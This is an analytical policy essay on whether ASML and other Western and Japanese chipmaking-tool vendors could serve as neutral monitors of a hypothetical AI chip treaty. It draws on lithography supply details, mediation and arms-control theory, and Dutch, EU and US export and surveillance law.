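# Whether Western chip-tool makers could be neutral monitors of an AI treaty

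## What toolmakers know, and what a treaty would ask of them

The largest AI systems run on specialised chips, and several groups of researchers have proposed international treaties that would cap how many of these chips countries make, or control where the chips go and what people run on them. The parties to any such treaty would need to verify that the others comply. Part of that work is monitoring known chips. A harder part is making sure that no party runs an undeclared fab, a chip factory that it should have reported under the treaty but didn't.

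Fabs depend on machines that very few companies can build. The main toolmakers are ASML in the Netherlands; Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron in Japan; and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. They ship the machines, install them and send engineers to repair them, so they already have much of the information a treaty body would want. But they are also subject to their home countries' laws and earn large sums in China, so it is unclear whether China, the United States and other parties could all trust their data.

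The treaty is still hypothetical. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

### What a scanner does

A scanner is a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* compares it to an old slide projector. Light passes through a mask, a stencil that carries the pattern, and optics project the image onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern, deposit new material and inspect the result. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, and a leading processor can have more than 70.

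Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which in the better models comes from a 193-nanometre laser. The best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller features. The newest scanners use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces this light by striking droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). Almost all solid materials absorb EUV, so these scanners steer it with mirrors instead of the glass lenses used in older machines, according to *The world's most complex machine* (Works in Progress).

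The industry also labels generations of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Immersion scanners can easily make 28-nanometre chips. A fab can use them to make chips down to about 7 nanometres by exposing the same wafer several times with different masks. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* describes this method as costly and damaging to yield, the share of chips that work. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses it despite these drawbacks. For chips at 5 nanometres and below, which include the most advanced AI chips, Gilli and colleagues see no current alternative to EUV. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so a treaty body would mostly be looking for immersion scanners there.

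ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. It also has an estimated 98.7% of the market for immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and delivers roughly 130 of them in a typical year. Nikon makes immersion scanners too, but a treaty body that wanted records on advanced scanners would, in practice, be dealing with one Dutch company. Other vendors have the records on the rest of the production line. For instance, Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating in EUV production, and KLA leads in inspection.

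### Why fabs need the vendor after the sale

An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers, and it has to hold tolerances often smaller than an atom through months of continuous running. According to Gilli and colleagues, this takes constant calibration, spare parts, software updates and hands-on work by engineers who train for nearly a year before ASML lets them work on a machine unsupervised. Much of the skill is hard to write down. In one account, an engineer caught a coming failure by feeling a very slight warp in a cooling hose.

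Fabs also have a commercial reason to depend on toolmakers. ASML says on its *Customer support* page that a stopped machine costs thousands of euros per minute. It employs around 10,000 support staff and fills more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours, from stocks it keeps near customers. Losing this service would quickly hurt a fab's operations, at least on EUV machines. Fabs depend less on it for older DUV machines, some of which Chinese fabs have learned to keep running by other means.

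### What the vendor learns, and what it could confirm

Delivery records are the simplest case. Outsiders can only estimate how many immersion scanners China has. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports a count that includes 270 ASML scanners able to make 7-nanometre chips. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, puts the number in operation at about 350. ASML could look up how many of China's scanners it supplied. Even old records remain relevant, because ASML says that almost every lithography system it has ever shipped is still in use at a customer's fab.

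A toolmaker that knows where it delivered a machine may not know where the machine is now. ASML sells a relocation service, so it will often know about a move because it carried it out. It also says it knows the location of every one of its EUV machines. But a machine that has been delivered and not installed needs no service and sends no data, and a party could in principle unpack it somewhere else. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, reportedly hold a reserve of ASML machines large enough for three years of growth, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

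Service work produces written records. One ASML job description, *Field Service Engineer*, lists work orders, field service reports, system problem reports and technical reports among the documents that go with a repair. The duties in a vacancy with the same title in Xiamen, China, include daily communication with the customer about machine status and maintenance. So ASML's staff in Chinese fabs already gather, for commercial reasons, a fair part of what an inspector would record.

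The remote link gives toolmakers the most information. According to *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (2025), slides that ASML systems engineer Eduard Gerhardt presented at an industry conference in December 2025, ASML has since 2005 used a secure network called secureWISE, which supports all of the company's equipment. Through it ASML monitors performance around the clock, downloads machine data on a schedule or on demand, delivers software patches and views a machine's screen. It can take control of the screen only if the fab's operator approves. The volume of machine data has tripled in ten years. The slides don't name any customers, so it is unclear from them whether fabs in China are on the network. SEMI, the industry association, mentions measurements of wafer focus, alignment and levelling among the data.

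@lithos_graphein makes the stronger claim that immersion scanners generate a stream of data "that even the fabs running these tools can't see", which ASML uses to improve its designs. If this is true, ASML knows things about how a scanner is used that the scanner's owner does not. But the claim comes from one anonymous engineer arguing against a proposed ban on servicing, and the value of the data is central to that argument. Gerhardt's account of large data flows from fabs to ASML is consistent with the claim but does not establish it, because the account does not cover what the fabs themselves can read.

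Each kind of record would let a treaty body test a particular statement, and each has an obvious way of failing.

| Vendor's record | Statement a treaty body might check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | "This party has declared every scanner that vendors shipped to it." | Resale through intermediaries |
| Location | "This scanner is still in its declared fab." | Storage, or a move without the vendor's help |
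| Service visits | "On this date the scanner with this serial number stood here and was running." | No knowledge of what happens between visits |
| Parts orders | "The declared scanners account for all the parts this party bought." | Hoarding, or parts from other sellers |
| Remote machine data | "This scanner has been idle since March", or "It has printed no more wafers than the fab declared." | The fab cuts the link or feeds it false data |

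All five statements concern machines that the vendor built. The one that matters most to a treaty, "there is no undeclared fab", requires showing both that every vendor-built scanner is accounted for and that no other scanners exist in useful numbers. Vendors can help only with the first.

### What vendors cannot see

ASML is already losing knowledge of what some of its scanners in China can do. Chinese fabs, including SMIC, are upgrading installed immersion scanners with reverse-engineered and grey-market components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The upgrades are meant to improve throughput and overlay, the precision with which one layer lines up with the next. Third-party engineers do some of the work. ASML may well know where such a machine is, but its records of the machine's parts and capabilities will be out of date. The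 MATCH Act, a US bill of April 2026 to restrict sales and servicing of DUV scanners in China, would make this gap in ASML's knowledge much larger.

Some scanners were never built, sold or serviced by a Western or Japanese vendor. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters) reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun producing an immersion scanner and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Two days later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the company was delivering its first five for testing in fabs. In September the Financial Times, as relayed by TNW, reported instead that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai firm whose teams Aishengna had supposedly absorbed, was building its own machine and expected to produce 12 DUV scanners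 by the end of the year. Nobody has confirmed either account on the record.

China's domestic scanners are well behind ASML's. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's scanner to an ASML model from 2008, and UBS analysts put Chinese lithography roughly where ASML stood in 2004. SMIC is testing domestic scanners but still runs production on ASML's. Delays at Japanese component suppliers have held back output. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders think the lenses could come from the secondary market. Foreign component makers might therefore be able to tell a treaty body something about Chinese scanner production, though their order books would not include lenses bought second-hand.

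Vendor records cover nearly all immersion scanners in China today. Even if the two accounts describe separate machines, China would have made at most 17 such scanners in 2026, which is under 5% of the roughly 350 foreign-built ones. If Aishengna also met its target for 2027, the share would approach 10% by the end of that year. Tom's Hardware calls the target ambitious, and @lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will match the banned immersion scanners by 2030. The records' coverage will shrink, but nobody outside the Chinese programme can predict how fast with much confidence.

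EUV is further off. A prototype completed in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 produces EUV light but, as of August 2026, had not exposed a wafer. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed in October that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That same month the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source whose output Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts at just over 15 watts. ASML's production sources deliver around 600 watts. Experts cited in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade.

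Foreign vendors still see more of what Chinese fabs are doing in lithography than in other areas. Chinese suppliers provided 18% of lithography equipment in 2025, compared with more than 40% of etching and thin-film deposition equipment. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron will therefore know less about a new Chinese fab than ASML does.

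### What the verification proposals ask for

Work on verifying AI treaties has mostly focused on tracking chips. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) drew on nuclear experience to argue that verification is manageable if governments prepare ways to check hardware in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight later proposals. According to their tables, Wasil and colleagues (2024) call for fab inspections and a registry of chip locations; Scher and Thiergart (2025) and Harack and colleagues (2025) call for both, plus tracking of chip production. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 combines production tracking and a chip registry with caps on production and with export controls on fab equipment, and would halt any fab that monitors cannot track. None of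 the tables has a row for tracking chipmaking machines after delivery. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking the machines alongside the chips, but they do not say who would operate the control regime or collect the machine data, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The rationale for the omission is that a covert fab could not produce frontier AI chips today, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, because the necessary plant is too large and complex to hide. Secret fabs become feasible only as the amount of computing that a treaty must control falls, and by then hidden data centres, which are smaller, would be the more pressing problem. Tracking machines is therefore less urgent than tracking chips, but still useful, because scanners last for decades and a register is easiest to start while one company still knows where most of them went.

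### Four tests of neutrality

Here, a neutral monitor is one that reports accurately, treats all parties alike, passes nothing to one side alone and cannot be withdrawn by one side. An ASML engineer might visit a fab in Shanghai, and ASML might then report to the treaty body that a certain scanner is in place and running.

The report meets the test of *accuracy* if the scanner is there and running, and if ASML would have reported its absence just as readily. *Equal treatment* means that ASML files the same reports, as often and in as much detail, on scanners in American fabs. The report fails the test of *no private disclosure* if the engineer's notes on the fab's output also reach Washington without Beijing's knowledge. *Access that one side cannot end* means that no single government can stop the visits. The United States or the Netherlands might stop them by ordering ASML to withdraw its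 engineers, and China, as the inspected state (the party whose machines the others are checking), might turn the engineers away at the gate.

A vendor can pass one of these tests and fail another, and some features of the machines help with one test but hurt with another. If scanners do produce data that fabs cannot read, the data would be hard for a fab to forge, which helps accuracy. But the Chinese government could not tell what data was leaving its own factories or who else was reading it.

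## When a monitor with known loyalties is believed

Every party to a treaty would know about ASML's Chinese sales and its duties under Dutch law before reading the company's first report. Political scientists have worked out when a rational listener should believe a source with known loyalties. A listener who knows which way a source leans can correct for the bias, which limits the damage. But the correction depends on the listener, so an American official and a Chinese official could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same ASML report.

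### Advice that goes against the grain

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked how a rational decision-maker should use advice that is sometimes wrong. An adviser in this model recommends each option with a certain probability, and a biased adviser's probabilities tilt towards a favourite. Suppose a minister consults an adviser who likes buying fighter jets. The adviser recommends the jets when they are a good purchase and often when they aren't, so the minister learns little from a yes. But the adviser would hardly ever say no to a good purchase, so a no is strong evidence against the jets. A neutral adviser's no is weaker evidence, and may not sway a minister who already wanted the jets.

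Calvert concluded that a rational person will sometimes prefer advisers who share their own leaning, even when those advisers are no easier to consult than neutral ones. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from an adviser known to favor a policy can alert a leader to its dangers before the leader commits to it.

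The argument applies fairly directly to a vendor. Accusing China of hiding a scanner would put ASML's sales there at risk. If ASML reported a missing scanner anyway, the other parties should take the report more seriously than if it came from someone with nothing to lose. A report from ASML that everything is in order should count for less, because ASML has a commercial interest in that being true.

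This only works if listeners know which way the source leans, and ASML could lean either way. Its Chinese sales give it a reason to keep quiet about violations in China, while pressure from Washington and The Hague could give it a reason to allege them. An American official who thinks mostly about the sales will find an alarm credible because it goes against ASML's interest, while a Chinese official who thinks mostly about the pressure will see the same alarm as American policy. Both are reasoning logically, but they disagree about which influence is stronger. A listener who doesn't know which is stronger can't give extra weight to a report of violations or to a report of none.

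### Kydd's mediators

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, studied mediators who, unlike Calvert's advisers, choose their words for effect. He began with two cases. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with the British and would have wanted Argentina to believe it even if it were false.

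In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Serbia, and the Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. On Kydd's account he believed the Russians because they were on his side and had no wish to frighten him into a needless concession. (Kydd notes a rival account, in which Russia had already stopped backing Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.)

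Haig's failure is easy to understand, but Kydd also finds, more surprisingly, that a mediator who favours neither side fails. In the model, one state holds most of a disputed good and must decide how much to concede to a rival without knowing whether the rival is willing to fight. The mediator has some private information about the rival's resolve. In Kydd's illustration, the holder has 60% of the good and a 40% chance of winning a fight. The rival is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to fight over the present division, and the mediator's information is right 60% of the time.

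Suppose the mediator learns that the rival is probably unwilling to fight. If the mediator says so and the holder believes it, the holder offers the rival half of the good. Under Kydd's formulas, the chance of conflict is then 20%, because the information could be wrong and the offer too small. If the mediator lies and says that the rival probably will fight, the holder offers about 58% and the chance of conflict falls to about 3%. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore always say that the rival probably will fight. The holder can work this out, so it disregards what the mediator says.

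To be believed, the mediator must also want the holder to keep its share, enough to accept some extra risk of conflict to avoid a needless concession. But it can't be too much more partisan than the holder, or it would suppress true warnings. At the values above, and with conflict equally costly to both, the mediator must care roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much about the holder's share as the holder does.

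Under a chip treaty, Washington's concession would be to keep to its own cap instead of building more chips in case China is cheating. A report that China is complying is a reason to make that concession. By Kydd's reasoning, Washington should believe that report most readily from a monitor that shares its worries and would have been glad to warn it. Washington could take a Western vendor's clean report on a Shanghai fab seriously for the same reason that Belgrade took the Russian warning seriously. But that wouldn't ease Beijing's doubts about American fabs. Beijing would need a monitor sympathetic to China, and none of the main vendors is Chinese.

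The same reasoning should worry anyone who hopes an international secretariat would solve the problem. Its staff might favour no country but still want the treaty to survive, which would tempt them to call every party compliant.

### How well the result has held up

As supporting evidence, Kydd cites a study that found neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. Another study, of crises between 1918 and 1988, found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally, which fits the idea that a mediator gets its friend to concede. But Kydd acknowledges that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have used threats and rewards instead of persuasion.

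The most important objection for toolmakers is that Kydd assumes the mediator already knows something about the rival. Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that a mediator who knows only what the disputants say can achieve nothing that they couldn't achieve by talking to each other. This holds whatever the mediator's bias and however the talks are arranged. If the mediator passes on credible information, each side has the same reason to bluff to the mediator as to its opponent. The two sides may be honest with a mediator who can't pass on anything credible, but that honesty doesn't help anyone.

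Fey and Ramsay then reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states that an earlier researcher had used to show that mediation works. They found that when mediators only carried information and had no independent source, mediation had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Their example of a mediator with such a source is Robert Gates, who brought American intelligence and war-gaming results to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. A draft of the same paper extends the argument to international institutions. An institution that relies on states' reports about themselves has the same problem as a mediator who only carries information, but it may avoid that problem by monitoring behaviour directly.

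Vendors' direct access to the equipment is a good argument for using them as monitors, even if they aren't neutral. ASML's engineers work beside the scanners and can observe them directly, while a treaty body that collects declarations from governments knows only what governments choose to declare. This advantage lasts only as long as ASML's information is independent of the inspected state. If a fab fed false data into the remote link, ASML would be reporting what that state wanted it to report.

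Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, is less encouraging for vendors. The 2003 model deals with calling bluffs, but a treaty also requires two wary parties to trust each other enough to cooperate. The later paper found that, in a single encounter, a mediator can't build this trust if it is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation. It has to care about the issue and hold a moderate position on it. A mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can still be effective if its bias is limited.

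A mediator can build a reputation for honesty only if someone can check its statements afterwards. In a 2002 draft, Kydd pointed out that this is hard in bargaining, because once the holder has made a generous offer, nobody finds out whether the rival would have fought. A report about a scanner is much easier to check. If ASML says that a machine with a given serial number is in a given hall, someone else can go and read the plate. A vendor could therefore build a record of accurate reports on the location and operation of machines, though less easily on claims that nothing is hidden elsewhere.

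Caring about reputation can also make an adviser less honest. The economist Stephen Morris modelled an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but fears looking biased. That adviser has a reason to lie, and if the fear is strong enough, the advice carries no information. If ASML had spent years denying that it worked for Washington, it might withhold a true warning about a Chinese fab to look independent.

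### What one report is worth

A worked example shows how much these suspicions matter. Suppose the prior chance of a violation is 10%, so 1,000 inspections cover 100 violations and 900 clean cases. An honest monitor catches 80% of violations and raises false alarms in 2% of clean cases. It therefore raises 80 true alarms and 18 false ones, so the chance of a violation after an alarm is 82%. Of its 902 clean reports, 20 are missed violations, so the chance of a violation after a clean report is 2.2%.

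If observers think that political pressure has raised the false alarms to 30% of clean cases, they will expect 270 false alarms alongside the 80 true ones, and the same alarm will imply only a 23% chance of a violation. Their suspicion alone greatly weakens the accusation, even if the monitor has changed nothing about its work.

A vendor protecting its sales would distort its reports the other way. If it hides half of the violations it finds, 60 of the 100 go unreported. The chance of a violation after a clean report is then 6.4%, almost three times the figure for an honest monitor.

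| How observers see the monitor | Violations reported | False alarms | Chance of a violation after an alarm | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 2% | 82% | 2.2% |
| Under pressure to accuse | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3.1% |
| Hides half of the violations it finds | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6.4% |
| Hides half, and accuses only when almost certain | 40% | 0.2% | 96% | 6.3% |

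The last row illustrates Calvert's point with numbers. Hiding violations doesn't make a vendor's alarms more convincing, and in the third row it makes them less so. An alarm that goes against the vendor's interest is strong evidence only if the vendor's reluctance suppresses false alarms more than true ones. That seems plausible for a company that would want to be very sure before accusing a large customer. Models of bribed supervisors and experiments on auditors address how far money distorts reports in practice.

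Similarly, a clean report from a monitor that is eager to accuse is more reassuring than an honest monitor's only if eagerness makes it search harder. In the second row such a report is slightly less reassuring, because the eager monitor finds no more violations and gives fewer clean fabs a clean report. If it also searched harder and caught 95% of violations, its clean report would leave only a 0.8% chance of a violation. American officials would have good reason to trust a clean report from a hostile monitor if it was also thorough, and less reason otherwise.

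### The inspected state already knows

As the inspected state, China already knows whether it has an undeclared fab, so it learns nothing about its own conduct from these percentages. It wants to know what others will conclude from a monitor's reports, and what else the monitor will learn while preparing them.

A compliant state's main worry about the reports is false accusation. An honest monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate has an 18% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant state at least once in ten independent reports. If the monitor is under pressure and its false-alarm rate is 30%, that chance is 97%. The state can then expect an accusation whatever it does, and it gains less by complying, because cheating raises the chance of an alarm in each report from 30% to 80%, rather than from 2% to 80%. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that in arms control generally,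 more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain because compliance might still lead to punishment.

The other parties have to infer whether the inspected state has complied, and they most fear a missed violation. Requiring ASML to have two kinds of evidence before it reports a missing scanner would protect the inspected state from false accusations, but it would also let more violations go unreported. Since the United States and China would both be inspected, each would want this rule at home and one that requires less evidence abroad.

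Kydd's draft gives a reason why an inspected state might accept a monitor that leans towards its rival. If only states with something to hide turn down a mediator, then refusing reveals that a state has something to hide, so even a state that dislikes the mediator does better to accept. This depends on everyone reading a refusal as a sign of weakness, which Kydd treats as a social norm that may or may not exist. *Biased Mediation* reaches a related conclusion, that parties with a lot of private information will accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too large. But a state can also refuse inspection for an innocent reason, to protect other secrets in the same building.

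### Why the same inspection costs more when a rival's friend carries it out

Coe and Vaynman built their theory of arms control around this problem. In their model, state A watches state B, which could arm in secret. They begin by asking how good the monitoring has to be for B to prefer compliance. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded, and λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. G is what B would gain by ending up armed instead of caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A higher τ makes the left side larger, so there is a minimum level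 of monitoring below which B will cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

Openness also has a maximum, called the security requirement. Inspectors who look for banned weapons see other things too, and what they see may help A in a war or an arms race. Past a certain level of openness, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and B, expecting this, won't open up that far. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

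Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case of failure. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection of it would have exposed his security arrangements. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, without allowing for how often a compliant state would also refuse inspection.

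The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is one success. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much. It later proposed inspectors at a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. This arrangement might have missed some violations, but it would have detected enough of them, and both sides could accept what the inspectors would learn.

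For AI the trade-off may be at least as hard. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that improvements in monitoring technology don't always help, because they can also make spying easier. A remote link that reported every wafer a scanner exposed would make cheating harder to hide, but would also reveal a great deal about a fab's output.

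Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor as a solution. It would look at everything but report only whether the state was complying. They add that both sides would have to trust the monitor, and that a state might worry that it favours the other side and would not report evidence of cheating, or that a rival could penetrate it and collect the information it was supposed to keep secret.

A toolmaker raises both doubts, and each narrows the range of possible deals from a different end. An engineer checking that a scanner is in its declared place could easily notice the grey-market parts that some Chinese fabs have fitted. The treaty body doesn't need that information, but it would be very useful to a US official who wanted to tighten export controls. An inspector with no ties to Washington could examine the same machine and find the same things, but the engineer's visit would pose a greater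 risk to China, because Beijing would have to assume that anything the engineer saw might reach Washington. This reduces the maximum openness China would accept.

If a vendor hides half of the violations it finds to protect its sales, the other parties will hear of no more than half of all violations, even with full access to the fab. If the treaty requires more transparency than that, opening the fab further won't help.

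China has one reason to find vendors less threatening than new inspectors. Its fabs already let ASML's engineers in, so a treaty would add only the exposure that went beyond ordinary service. But today the fab decides when to call an engineer, and a treaty would take away some of that choice. The treaty could copy the missile sensor by asking ASML to report only a serial number, a place and a date, but the engineer would still have seen the rest of the fab.

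## What Dutch, US, Japanese and Chinese law can compel

China worries that an ASML engineer's observations could end up in Washington, and whether they could depends partly on the law. A vendor's home state may be able to make it hand over data, or forbid it to share data or service a machine, and may be able to do either without the other treaty parties finding out. China has its own powers over anything that happens inside a Chinese fab. Legislators wrote none of these laws with an AI treaty in mind, so applying them to one takes interpretation, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about several of the readings below.

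### The Netherlands and the European Union

The Dutch government keeps EUV scanners out of China and requires ASML to get a licence before sending certain more advanced immersion models there, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. The legal framework is the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. The regulation has a common control list for all member states and lets each government control other items for public security reasons. The Dutch government used that option in 2023 for some immersion scanners and extended the controls to two older models in 2024.

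Servicing is less tightly controlled. The regulation treats repair and maintenance as technical assistance, which needs authorisation mainly when the machine may serve a weapons programme or a military user in a country under an arms embargo. But shipping a spare part out of the EU is itself an export, as is sending a software patch or a controlled technical document, even by email. The government could therefore stop most serious repairs by refusing licences for parts and software, without banning engineers' visits. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan currently let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including models the companies can no longer sell there.

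A refusal can stay fairly private, because the ministry sends its decision to the applicant and doesn't have to publish it. EU market-abuse rules would require ASML, as a listed company, to disclose a refusal big enough to move its share price, but losing permission to visit one fab is very unlikely to do that.

Exporters must also keep shipment documents for at least five years and show them to the authorities on request. Dutch administrative law more broadly lets supervisors demand business records they reasonably need. These powers clearly cover delivery records and parts orders. An engineer's note about a neighbouring machine has a weaker link to any export, but the government could make reporting such information a condition of a licence.

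The Dutch intelligence services have broader powers. Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, they may ask any person or company to hand over data voluntarily. They can compel communications providers to supply data and, with prior approval from an independent board, hack computers. A toolmaker isn't obviously a communications provider, so the services would usually ask ASML for data rather than compel it. Anyone who helps them must keep it secret, so China couldn't infer from ASML's silence that it had shared nothing.

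The Dutch government can go further in an emergency. In September 2025 it invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, against Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, which gave the economics minister power to block company decisions that would harm production capacity in Europe. The minister suspended the order in November as trade talks with Beijing progressed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). Using a law about the supply of goods to stop ASML from reporting to a treaty body would be a stretch, but Chinese officials have seen that the Dutch government will intervene in a company's decisions when it thinks economic security is at stake.

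The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles users in the EU to the data their connected machines generate. Intel could probably use it to see much of the data its scanners in Ireland send to ASML, whereas a fab in Shanghai has no such right. A treaty could give every inspected fab the same right, which would also ease Beijing's concern about data leaving Chinese factories without the fabs being able to read it.

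### How American rules reach a Dutch machine

The main American instrument is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. It has several versions for different targets. For chipmaking machines bound for China, the test runs roughly like this:

1. The machine must be of a type that the rule lists, such as certain lithography scanners.
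2. It must be the direct product of American software or technology, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is, or contain a chip that would meet this test. Almost any modern scanner contains such a chip.
3. The seller must know that the machine is going to China or another listed destination. A parallel version asks instead whether certain blacklisted Chinese companies are involved in the deal.
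4. The machine must not come from an exempt country. The Netherlands and Japan are both exempt.
5. If the machine meets all these conditions, the exporter needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce, which will usually refuse it.

ASML is exempted only at step four. The exemption is part of a Commerce regulation, so the department can remove it without the approval of Congress or the Dutch. It made a similar change in October 2023. US rules normally don't cover foreign goods with only a small share of US content, but Commerce cut the permitted share to zero for some scanners unless the exporting country controlled them itself. When the Netherlands extended its own controls to two of ASML's older models in 2024, decisions on those models returned to the Dutch government.

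Under a separate rule, US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if they only service a machine with nothing American in it. Toolmakers pulled American staff out of Chinese fabs when the rule took effect in October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or close allies, so an American working for ASML no longer needs a licence for this work.

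That exemption doesn't help American toolmakers. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials aren't allowed to service equipment at the restricted Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, according to ChinaTalk. So three of the seven main vendors already can't provide service records from the fabs that a treaty body would most want to see.

Commerce can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and companies must keep records of controlled exports for five years and produce them on request. ASML can't simply ignore such demands, because it has large American subsidiaries, including Cymer in San Diego, which makes light sources for its DUV scanners. A subsidiary must also produce files from its parent's offices in Veldhoven if the subsidiary controls those files. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign secrecy law doesn't by itself stop an American court from ordering a company to produce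 documents.

American authorities may find the remote link easier to reach. In 2025 PDF Solutions, a Californian company, bought secureWISE, the network that ASML uses to collect machine data, and American authorities can serve orders on PDF Solutions directly. Those orders would yield little if the network carries only encrypted traffic that PDF Solutions can't read, but Beijing would want proof of that before relying on the link.

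The US government can use some of its powers in secret. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, which it doesn't publish. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from a communications provider and forbid the provider to disclose the demand. American intelligence agencies can target a foreign company's networks abroad without serving the company an order.

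### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the US House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The bill would force the Netherlands and Japan to choose between matching American controls and having those controls applied to their equipment. If US officials could not certify within 150 days of enactment that all allied countries that make the relevant equipment had adopted equivalent restrictions, they would have to extend American controls to equipment from the countries that hadn't. They would also have to require a US licence for servicing at covered Chinese fabs, with a policy of refusing it. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The Act would expire after five years.

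The bill defines servicing as in-person or remote work, including installation, testing, diagnosis and software updates. A ban would end ordinary service visits and cut off much of the remote data. Reading a serial number isn't on the list, so ASML could arguably still send someone to do only that, but a fab would have no commercial reason to admit an engineer who couldn't make repairs.

The bill covers the fabs of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, but not existing advanced fabs in China that foreign companies own and run. ASML could keep servicing Samsung's fab in Xi'an but not SMIC's in Shanghai. A monitor under those rules would fail the test of equal treatment even within China.

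Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. It has the same deadline, waiver and refusal of servicing licences as the House bill, but no expiry date. Before acting, US officials would also have to judge each allied country separately and certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. In the House bill, an ally's failure to match the controls is enough.

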